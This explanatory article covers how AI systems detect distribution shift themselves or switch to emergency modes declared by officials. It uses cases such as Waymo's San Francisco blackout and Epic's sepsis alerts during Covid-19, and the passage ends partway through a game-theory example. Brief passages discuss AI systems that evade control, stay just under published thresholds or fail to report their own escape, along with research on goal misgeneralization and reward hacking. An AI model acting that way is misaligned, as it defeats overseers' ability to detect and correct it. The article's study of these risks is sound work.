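# Declared emergency modes and self-detected distribution shift in AI systems

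## What are self-detected shifts and declared emergency modes?

Developers train and test AI systems mostly on ordinary conditions. An emergency can expose many of them to unfamiliar conditions within the same hour. Their behaviour can then change either because each system detects the shift itself or because someone outside declares an emergency and switches them all to an emergency mode at once.

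On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis encountered dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them, but some cars first asked the company to confirm the choice, and the requests piled up. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park.

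In self-detection, a system, or a monitor attached to it, infers from the system's own inputs and outputs that conditions have changed, as when a car detects through its cameras that the traffic lights have failed. A declared emergency mode is a set of changed operating rules, prepared in advance, that takes effect for many systems when an authorised party announces it. Waymo's order to park was close to this, with the company as the authorised party, but it reached only Waymo's own cars. Both routes lead to a fallback, meaning simpler or more restricted behaviour, such as stopping, slowing down or asking a person for help. They rely on different information. A car at one dark junction cannot distinguish a blown fuse from a blackout, while a power company can monitor the whole grid but cannot see that a lorry is double-parked at that junction. Waymo's remedy after the outage was to start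 sending its cars information about regional power cuts.

### Detecting a shift from the inside

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions developers used to build a model and those it now encounters. Some shift is always present. Developers use curated sets of tasks in the final stage of training the most advanced language models, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a gap between those tasks and real use as inevitable. A detector that flagged every difference would raise alerts constantly, so it has to distinguish the differences that are large enough to matter.

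A detector usually scores each input, with higher scores meant for inputs that look less like the ordinary data, and flags any input whose score passes a threshold. Researchers judge the detector by two rates, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines as the fractions of ordinary and of unfamiliar inputs that it flags. A flagged ordinary input is a false alarm, and an unflagged unfamiliar input is a miss. The terms also apply to whole emergencies, where a false alarm is a signal given when there is no crisis and a miss is a real crisis that a detector or an official fails to signal.

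Suppose a car scores every junction for strangeness, and on ordinary days the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Engineers who accept false alarms at 1% of ordinary junctions would set the threshold at about 73. They need only ordinary driving data to do this, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) includes a proof that its detector, calibrated on ordinary data alone, keeps to the false-alarm rate its users choose. But the engineers cannot use this data to work out how many dark junctions they will miss. If dark junctions score 70 on average, with the same spread, the detector flags 37% of them and misses 63%. To catch 95%, the engineers would have to lower the threshold to about 54, and then 36% of ordinary junctions would also set it off. If dark junctions scored 90 on average, the original threshold would catch 95% of them.

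Moving the threshold therefore only trades one error for the other. *ASAT* (2025) explains that the severity of this trade-off depends on how much the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Only a better score reduces that overlap. Benchmarks often report the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random ordinary one, which can hide the problem. For the dark junctions that average 70, this probability is 92%, yet the detector must raise a false alarm at more than a third of ordinary junctions to catch nearly all the dark ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) argues for reporting the false-alarm rate directly, because a detector in service runs at a single threshold and incurs the false alarms at that threshold.

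The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an input is under the unfamiliar conditions than under the ordinary ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that no other score gives a better tradeoff between false alarms and missed shifts. But computing the ratio requires a description of the unfamiliar conditions, and no description exists for a crisis that nobody has faced before. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A carnival float is strange but mostly harmless. In a pandemic, a loan application may look ordinary even though past income no longer predicts future repayment in the usual way.

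### The parts of a declared mode

Any declared mode has five parts. The trigger is the condition or finding required to start the mode. The declarer is the person, body or published rule that can start it. The channel carries the signal to the systems or to the companies that run them. The changed rules specify what they do differently, and the exit condition ends the mode.

California has put all five into law for driverless cars with no human operator on board, in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), which became operative on 1 July 2026. The trigger is an emergency, defined as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The declarer can be any emergency response official, including dispatchers, police officers and first responders. The channel is a message to the manufacturer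 that identifies a place by address, intersection or coordinates. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The exit is set by an initial duration, which the message must include and an official may extend. Under rules set out in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars stay in or enter the zone.

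Each part can fail on its own. A well-drafted trigger does no good if the blackout that activates it also knocks out the mobile network the channel depends on. A mode with no exit condition lasts until someone remembers to end it.

An emergency mode can be declared without an official, through a rule-based trigger. This is a numerical condition, fixed in advance, that switches the mode on without a fresh decision. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. The halt is still external to each trader, because it does not depend on any of them noticing that something is wrong, and it binds even those who think nothing is. The rule resembles a detector with a threshold, except that a single rule covers all traders, it is based on a public number, and everyone has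 to act on the result. Like a detector, it does not respond to anything short of its threshold, so a fall of 6.9% does not trigger a halt, whatever the cause.

A discretionary trigger is a judgement that an authorised person or body makes at the time. The Californian police officer who closes a street to driverless cars is using one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give another to the US Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a very large AI model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's numerical thresholds for "catastrophic" include at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The trigger is still discretionary because someone has to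 judge whether harm on that scale is impending, and two careful people could disagree about that.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes choosing between automatic and deliberate responses based on the type of incident. Some losses of control are accidents, such as automated agents that drain a market or a power supply by competing too fast for people to step in. These accidents stop once something breaks the connection between the agents, so automatic circuit-breakers suit them. In other incidents, an AI system works against the response and adapts to it, and for these Gruetzemacher wants graduated steps that somebody has authorised. This is reasonable, since a system working to avoid a published threshold can try to stay just under it. But the scheme assumes that people already know which kind of incident they are facing, which may be in dispute in the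 first hour, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope.

### Outside crises and AI-caused emergencies

The FRONTIER Act and Gruetzemacher's scheme both deal with AI-caused emergencies, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A blackout or a pandemic is an outside crisis, one that AI systems did not cause but must operate in.

Most legal proposals address emergencies caused by AI. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), loss of control appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles in 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). RAND's *Strengthening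 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same kind of event. California's road-closure messages are an exception, but they cover only one kind of machine.

The difficulty of self-detection, by contrast, mainly concerns outside crises. When the power fails, a system's inputs change, so a detector has something to find. When a model escapes its developer's control, its inputs may look familiar to it, and AI systems elsewhere may receive nothing unusual. A model that is evading control also can't be relied on to report it, so other people have to notice. The FRONTIER Act would give part of that job to licensed outside verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary after determining that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

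The line between the two can blur. In San Francisco the outage came first, and the stalled taxis then became part of the emergency.

### Why a crisis could turn many models wrong at once

A model in new conditions may break, producing nonsense or freezing, or it may keep working skilfully towards the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a model that keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training and departs from it in the new setting. This can happen even if the developers rewarded exactly the right thing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated landscape earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert guide. When the researchers swapped the guide for one that took a wrong order,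 the agent followed it around the obstacles just as capably, and kept following as the penalties mounted, even though it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The stuck agent did less harm and would have been easier to catch, because a monitor that looks for incompetent behaviour would not flag an agent that competently follows the wrong guide.

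A crisis could reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes when this is most likely, using a true goal and a proxy, which is another goal that usually calls for the same actions. Let α be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy leads to worse results by the standard of the true goal, and β the share of such situations in deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one. For example, a purchasing system meant to keep a hospital supplied might learn to order as late and as cheaply as possible. If the two goals conflict in only one ordinary week out of a thousand, training does very little to teach the system the difference, but during a shortage they may conflict every week.

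It is much less clear how likely this is in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, partly because nobody could demonstrate conclusively which goal a system had learned. In a newer experiment, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers deliberately induced the failure in language models by training them on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The models came to choose answers by position, even though every training example was correct. Such experiments show that the failure can occur, but they give little idea of how often a blackout or an epidemic would cause it in a commercial system.

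If it did occur, it might well occur in many places at once. The simplest reason is that many systems are copies. Cars that run the same software share its flaws, and a city-wide outage exposes them all to the same conditions at the same time. Models from different companies can also share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

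Those comparisons probably overstate the dependence somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline, for instance when it accounts for question difficulty. The comparisons also use exam questions rather than emergencies. Still, the modest conclusion of *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), that a change of supplier or architecture is weak evidence of independence, seems right.

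Failures can also spread from one system to the next. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a conflict, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause a few automated systems to fail. Their errors enlarge the disturbance, which pushes other systems further from their training conditions, and those begin to fail as well. The essay presents a scenario without data. Its worst version assumes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but a cascade requires only that systems depend on one another's behaviour, as cars in a traffic jam do. Christiano expected people to fail too, because they would be afraid and their usual incentives would be breaking down, and some of those people would be the ones with the authority to declare an emergency.

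## Can an AI system tell that its circumstances have changed?

An AI system can often detect that its inputs have changed, sometimes within a second and without anyone's permission. Detecting that its outputs have become wrong is much harder. Developers can build self-detection in four main ways: score each input for novelty, compare a batch of recent inputs with older ones, accumulate evidence across successive inputs, or rely on a language model to flag anything unusual. These methods use different evidence, so one can miss a crisis that another detects.

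### Scoring one input at a time

A novelty score is the fastest method because it requires only the current input. Researchers often derive it from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute its confidence in each category. One kind of detector measures how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Another flags the image when the classifier has low confidence in every category.

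Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither of these is a measure of novelty. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns features that separate the two and need not learn any others. An aeroplane may share some of those features, and the classifier may then label it a dog with high confidence. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then checked whether a distance-based detector could pick out dogs. The detector gave a random dog a higher score than a random familiar image 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

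A classifier's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an image is unfamiliar. A photograph of several objects lowers confidence even if such photographs were common in the training data, and confidence can stay high for an image unlike anything in training. Across 14 image models, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that detectors would accept 95% of ordinary images. The confidence-based detectors missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

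The common remedies had limited benefits. Showing the classifier strange examples during training improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, a serious drawback for a system that has to keep working in a crisis. Adding an "anything else" category helped only with the kinds of strange examples included in training. For example, a classifier for keyboards and porcupines that learned the extra category from cups and skyscrapers correctly put bottles and cans there but failed with hamsters and mice.

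Detection improved slowly as models got larger. To find the limit of detection, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On their hardest set, even with features from the largest model, the classifier ranked a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order more than 5% of the time.

Another approach is to model the ordinary data directly and flag whatever that model rates as improbable. However, a more accurate model can make a worse detector, as a simple example from the same paper shows. Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although hardly any unfamiliar values fall near −2. It rates a random unfamiliar value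 as less probable than a random ordinary one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred so far below zero that it rates higher values as less probable than lower ones, does so 92% of the time, which is the best any score can do here.

### When detection is possible in principle

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether a cleverer algorithm could close the gap. In their framework, an algorithm trains on ordinary data alone and then meets a mixture in which a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar. Its risk, or average error, is

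R(α) = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out,

where R_in is its error on ordinary inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, this risk approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve. It has to do so for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar conditions within some specified range.

Detection is not learnable if the range includes everything, because some inputs can occur under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose an input is equally probable under each. The best rule accepts it if 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar and flags it if 90% are. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they carry no information about this share, α. The algorithm must still choose one rule, and that rule will be bad for some values of α.

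Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable, because a finite set of ordinary examples does not determine where ordinary conditions end. For the standard neural networks in the paper, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, though the number of possible images is enormous. The more useful positive result covers images that differ clearly from the ordinary ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives similar results for detectors judged by how well they rank inputs.

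Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data an algorithm needs may depend on the conditions it faces, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection then becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every ordinary one, because the algorithm can flag whatever lies further than that from all its training examples. It still isn't enough that unfamiliar and ordinary inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks tend to have helpful properties of this sort.

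The guarantee therefore assumes that inputs in a crisis differ enough from ordinary ones, which ordinary data can't confirm. A dark traffic light may well differ enough from a lit one, but if a loan application filed during a pandemic looks ordinary, no score based on that application alone can reveal that circumstances have changed.

### Building up evidence from many inputs

Even a weak detector becomes useful when a crisis delivers many inputs. If it flags 5% of ordinary images and 35% of unfamiliar ones, a single flag means little, but a jump in the flag rate between those levels is easy to notice. A batch test looks for changes of this kind. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a group of 200 reference X-rays and a group of 200 newer ones, then pooled all 400 and split them at random 999 times. If almost none of the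 random splits produces a gap as large as the real one, the groups probably come from different conditions.

Testing a batch of inputs can reveal changes that no single input shows. For example, one elderly patient is not unusual, but a ward with nobody under 70 may be. However, collecting a batch delays detection. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this approach on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system had taken before and after Covid-19 arrived. Their best test detected its arrival late. In a separate experiment, they artificially raised the proportion of male patients. With 500 images, the test never gave convincing evidence of the change, and with 4,000 it did so only after a 40% increase. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one might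 need months.

Whether a test detects a shift also depends on the period it examines. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicted deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their test detected no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the time before it, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they moved a 14-day window through the same records.

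A sequential test updates after every input and can raise an alarm at any moment, so there is no need to choose a batch in advance. *WATCH* (2025), which applies such tests to deployed AI, traces the general idea to Abraham Wald's work in 1945. Many recent versions work like gambling, and *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the running total as the capital of a bettor who wagers that conditions have changed.

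Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and bets, before each input, that its novelty score will land in the upper half of the ordinary range. A win increases the capital by half and a loss reduces it by half. The monitor raises an alarm if the capital reaches $100. While nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair and the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If a blackout pushes 90% of scores into the upper half, the capital will typically pass $100 after about 16 inputs.

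The same bettor would miss a milder change. If 60% of scores land in the upper half, bets this large lose money over time, because one win and one loss leave only 75 cents of each dollar. A bettor who staked a fifth of the capital each time would detect the change, but only after about 230 inputs. As *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out, a guarantee against false alarms does not provide a betting strategy suited to the shift. This simple bettor also loses money steadily when nothing has changed, and would have almost nothing left if a crisis came after a quiet year.

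Some of these tests have a subtler fault. They rank each new score among all the scores so far, so after a change the new scores join the comparison group and the crisis starts to look typical. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes this contamination and how to avoid it by comparing every new score with a fixed set of older data. A fixed set brings back an old problem, because somebody has to decide when ordinary conditions have changed permanently and the set needs replacing.

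### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All three methods can look for change without knowing whether the system's answers are right. In real data, Kore and colleagues found that their test flagged the arrival of Covid-19 even though the X-ray classifier's overall performance stayed about the same.

Badea and colleagues tested monitors on changes that affected a classifier's internal features but not its outputs. Their classifiers describe each X-ray with 1,024 features and combine these into a handful of outputs, so some changes to the features cancel out. When the researchers made only such changes, a monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six trials, and one that tracked the outputs raised none. When they altered the X-rays themselves, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of conditions and the output monitor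 in 52%. Output-based measures better predicted how much less accurate the classifiers' stated probabilities would become, although a feature-based measure was the better predictor under two other definitions of harm. Both classifiers had fallen short of the researchers' own quality standard on these images, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that the feature monitor consistently raised alarms over harmless changes.

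The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. The relationship between inputs and their right answers can change while the inputs look the same, which statisticians call concept shift. To detect it, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes, which are known only later. The Toronto model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks, so its operators would have to wait up to two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right.

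### What a language model can register

A language model can also detect a change from text. If a user mentions a blackout, or an agent opens a news page reporting one, the model can flag conditions as unusual without a special detector. However, its only evidence is the text it receives, and the flag comes from the same network whose reliability is in doubt.

Confidence is no better a guide here than with images. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96% of the time on the kind of text it had trained on. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based detectors missed more than 90% of examples from each of two other collections.

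Without recent text to go on, a model tends to assume the present is around the time its training data end. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The model's implicit present is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. Across 13 models with only their initial training, it fell on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. They also asked models directly for the current year, and those trained to follow instructions gave one within a year of the end of the data used for that later training.

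When the researchers told the models that it was some other year, the stated year matched the instruction 94.6% of the time across 351 years, but the implicit year matched it only 1.7% of the time. Further training on texts with altered dates moved the implicit year to the target in just one of eight models. A model that repeats the right date may therefore still complete sentences as if it were an earlier year.

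These 13 models had at most 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. An agent with a clock and a news search can also look up what it needs. But the split suggests that a model given any emergency notice as text could acknowledge the emergency correctly while much of its behavior stays the same.

### How nurses noticed a change in sepsis alerts

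The best-documented case of a crisis disrupting a medical AI system began in early 2020. The hospital software company Epic Systems sold a model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017. The model had not needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites.

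Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the sepsis model was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. The committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI made the decision, and its chair later helped write a letter about it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever was now often a sign of a virus instead.

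Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals' records on the date of the first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
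|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, which rose by 43% between the first row and the fifth even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

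The model could hardly have detected this. It scored patients one by one, and feverish patients were not unusual. It had no information about the spread of a new virus or the cancellation of routine operations. A simple counter attached to the model could have done better. For two months before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. A rule that raised an alarm at 12% would have gone off in the week that began 14 days after the first case, perhaps a week before Michigan acted. But this result relies on hindsight and on pooling data from 24 hospitals, and the share moved less regularly at the smaller ones. The counter would also have needed to track the share rather than the total number of alerts, which barely changed at first as the wards emptied.

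The counter and the nurses' reports could not show that the alerts were wrong. Once hospitals cancel routine surgery, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so a good model should flag a larger share of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they note that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections. The committee's decision was reasonable whether or not the alerts were correct, because staff who get too many alerts stop acting on them.

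The model had also performed poorly before Covid-19. In a test at a large academic centre, described in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. A monitor that used the months before Covid-19 as its baseline would have compared later performance with this poor standard.

Monitoring has improved since then. In 2024, Kore and colleagues described continually comparing a medical model's outputs with the correct answers as best practice. They wrote that hospitals commonly monitored performance but less often checked the inputs for shift. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* sets out a programme for health systems that combines prevention with responses to problems as they appear. Finlayson and colleagues had already urged hospitals to keep a channel open for reports from clinicians, particularly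 about new diseases and other surprises, and that advice still applies even with monitoring software.

Some systems also retrain the model when a test detects a shift. Subasri and colleagues simulated this on their Toronto records and reported a gain of 0.44 in ranking accuracy over a frozen model during the pandemic. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale and a perfect model scores 1, so the frozen model could have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing. A gain that large is unlikely to be typical.

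Even good models often raise false alarms when the events they detect are rare. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model detected 62% of those cases and correctly gave no alert for about 88% of the other patients, but it still gave six false alerts for every true one. A detector with similar accuracy for emergencies that happen once in several years would give even more false alerts for every true one.

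### Changes that only a local detector can find

Self-detection is still the only realistic defence against many small shifts. At one of the Toronto hospitals, the monitor detected changes in the number of two common blood tests, one related to heart failure and the other to blood clots. For patients with respiratory disease, the death-prediction model's ranking accuracy fell by 0.12, a serious loss. No health authority would declare an emergency because one hospital had altered its blood tests, and few people outside the hospital would have known.

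An outsider might also have raised a false alarm. Two of the other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the kind of official change that would attract attention, but the monitor detected no shift in the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues give further examples of local problems. A routine update to a hospital's record software can quietly change what a variable means, and one model for predicting hip fractures depended on which scanner had taken the image.

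Self-detection also has the advantages of speed and independence. A car that detects that a traffic light is out can slow down before anyone has reported a power cut, and a monitor can withhold a doubtful prediction without waiting for an official to agree. Some aircraft systems respond to their own faults in a similar way. Local detection is weaker when the same change reaches every site. In 2020, each hospital had to discover the rise in sepsis alerts from its own wards, and if the hospitals had had identical detectors, these would have tended to miss it together.

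## When does one shared signal do better than many separate detectors?

A declaration tends to work better than self-detection in a long crisis but worse in a short one. The crisis length at which a declaration becomes better depends on how often the detectors and the declarer catch a crisis, and on how long the declarer takes.

In an invented example, a crisis affects 1,000 AI systems, and each hour that one of them runs in its normal mode counts as an hour of exposure. Each system has a detector that catches the crisis immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise never catches it. A declarer catches the crisis with probability 0.9, but only after 6 hours, and its declaration then switches every system to its fallback.

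If the crisis lasts 48 hours, self-detection alone leaves an average of 400 systems running normally throughout, for a total of 19,200 hours of exposure. With declaration alone, every system runs normally for 6 hours if the declarer catches the crisis and for 48 if not. That averages 10.2 hours per system, or 10,200 hours in total. With both, only the systems whose detectors missed the crisis have to wait for the declarer, so the total is 40% of 10,200, or 4,080 hours.

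| Length of crisis | Exposure with self-detection alone | With declaration alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 19,200 | 10,200 | 4,080 |
| 18 hours | 7,200 | 7,200 | 2,880 |
| Half an hour | 200 | 500 | 200 |

The half-hour crisis ends before any declaration arrives, so without detectors all 1,000 systems run straight through it.

More generally, let p be the probability that a detector catches the crisis, q the probability that the declarer does, and T the length of the crisis. Declaration alone gives less exposure on average if its delay is shorter than T × (q − p) / q. For the 48-hour crisis, that limit is 16 hours. If the declarer is no more likely than a detector to catch the crisis, the limit is zero or negative, so even an immediate declaration would not reduce average exposure.

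### When detectors fail together

Whether the detectors fail separately or all at once doesn't change these averages, but it does change the risk of a disaster. If they fail independently, the number that miss the crisis will almost always be between 350 and 450. If they are copies with one shared blind spot, all 1,000 will either catch it or miss it. The average exposure in the 48-hour crisis is still 19,200 hours, but there is now a 60% chance of no exposure and a 40% chance of 48,000 hours.

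A declaration also switches either every system or none. Used alone, it leaves a 10% chance that every system stays in normal mode for the whole crisis. Someone who mainly wants to avoid total failure should therefore prefer 1,000 independent detectors to the declarer, and the declarer to 1,000 copies of one detector.

Real AI systems are probably closer to the copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how one sentence bears on another, in 1,000 examples that 100 people had each labelled. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

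effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, so even 1,000 detectors with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. Detecting a crisis is a different task, and the correlation there could be higher or lower.

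When models from different suppliers both get a question wrong, they can give the same wrong answer almost every time. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of such questions. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

The declarer can share the detectors' blind spots as well. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

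chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of language models that check the same claims. In the worked example, a given detector and the declarer both miss the crisis 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if the detectors miss every crisis that the declarer misses. In the second case, average exposure with both in place rises from 4,080 hours to 6,600, which is still lower than with either alone.

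The formula also shows why using different models can help only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under a second method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates also mattered, so a more accurate second checker can help more than one that differs more from the first.

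People may complement the detectors better than more detectors would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the human figure compares people with one another, not with the models, so it is only weak evidence that a human declarer would catch what the models miss.

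### The cost of false alarms

Suppose each detector raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, and each false alarm puts its system into fallback for a day. Across 1,000 systems, this wastes 3,650 system-days a year. A false declaration that puts all 1,000 systems into fallback for a day wastes 1,000 system-days, so three false declarations a year would still waste less time than the detectors' false alarms.

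The timing is very different, though. The detectors' false alarms take out about ten systems a day, and if these are taxis, passengers will hardly notice. A false declaration takes out all 1,000 at once and leaves no taxis to replace them. If the harm grew with the square of the number of systems out on the same day, one false declaration would do as much harm as about 25 years of the detectors' false alarms. Detectors that share a flaw would be no safer, because they would stop all 1,000 systems on three or four days a year without anybody deciding to.

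The tolerable number of false declarations depends on how harmful the real crises are. In the 48-hour crisis, adding the declarer to the detectors prevents 15,120 hours of exposure, while a false declaration that lasts a day causes 24,000 hours of needless fallback. If an hour of each is equally harmful, the declarer does more good than harm only if there are fewer than about 0.6 false declarations per real crisis. If an hour of exposure is ten times as harmful, about six per real crisis would be acceptable. Engineers can estimate the detection rates, but the relative harm is a value judgement, and people who disagree about it will want declarers with different thresholds.

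### What a public announcement adds

A system's best action often depends on what other systems do, as well as on whether there is a crisis. The arithmetic so far has included only the crisis. A trading program that leaves a falling market makes conditions worse for the programs that stay, as happened in the US flash crash of 2010.

Suppose two driverless-taxi companies share a two-lane bridge out of a city. In a flood, both companies do best if all their cars use both lanes to leave. If only one company switches, its cars meet the other company's head-on, and the harm is greater than the benefit of switching together. Floods are rare, so without news of one, each company sticks to its normal rule.

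Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that private messages may not solve a problem of this kind, however many arrive. Suppose company A learns of the flood and its computer automatically notifies company B. B's computer automatically replies to confirm, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

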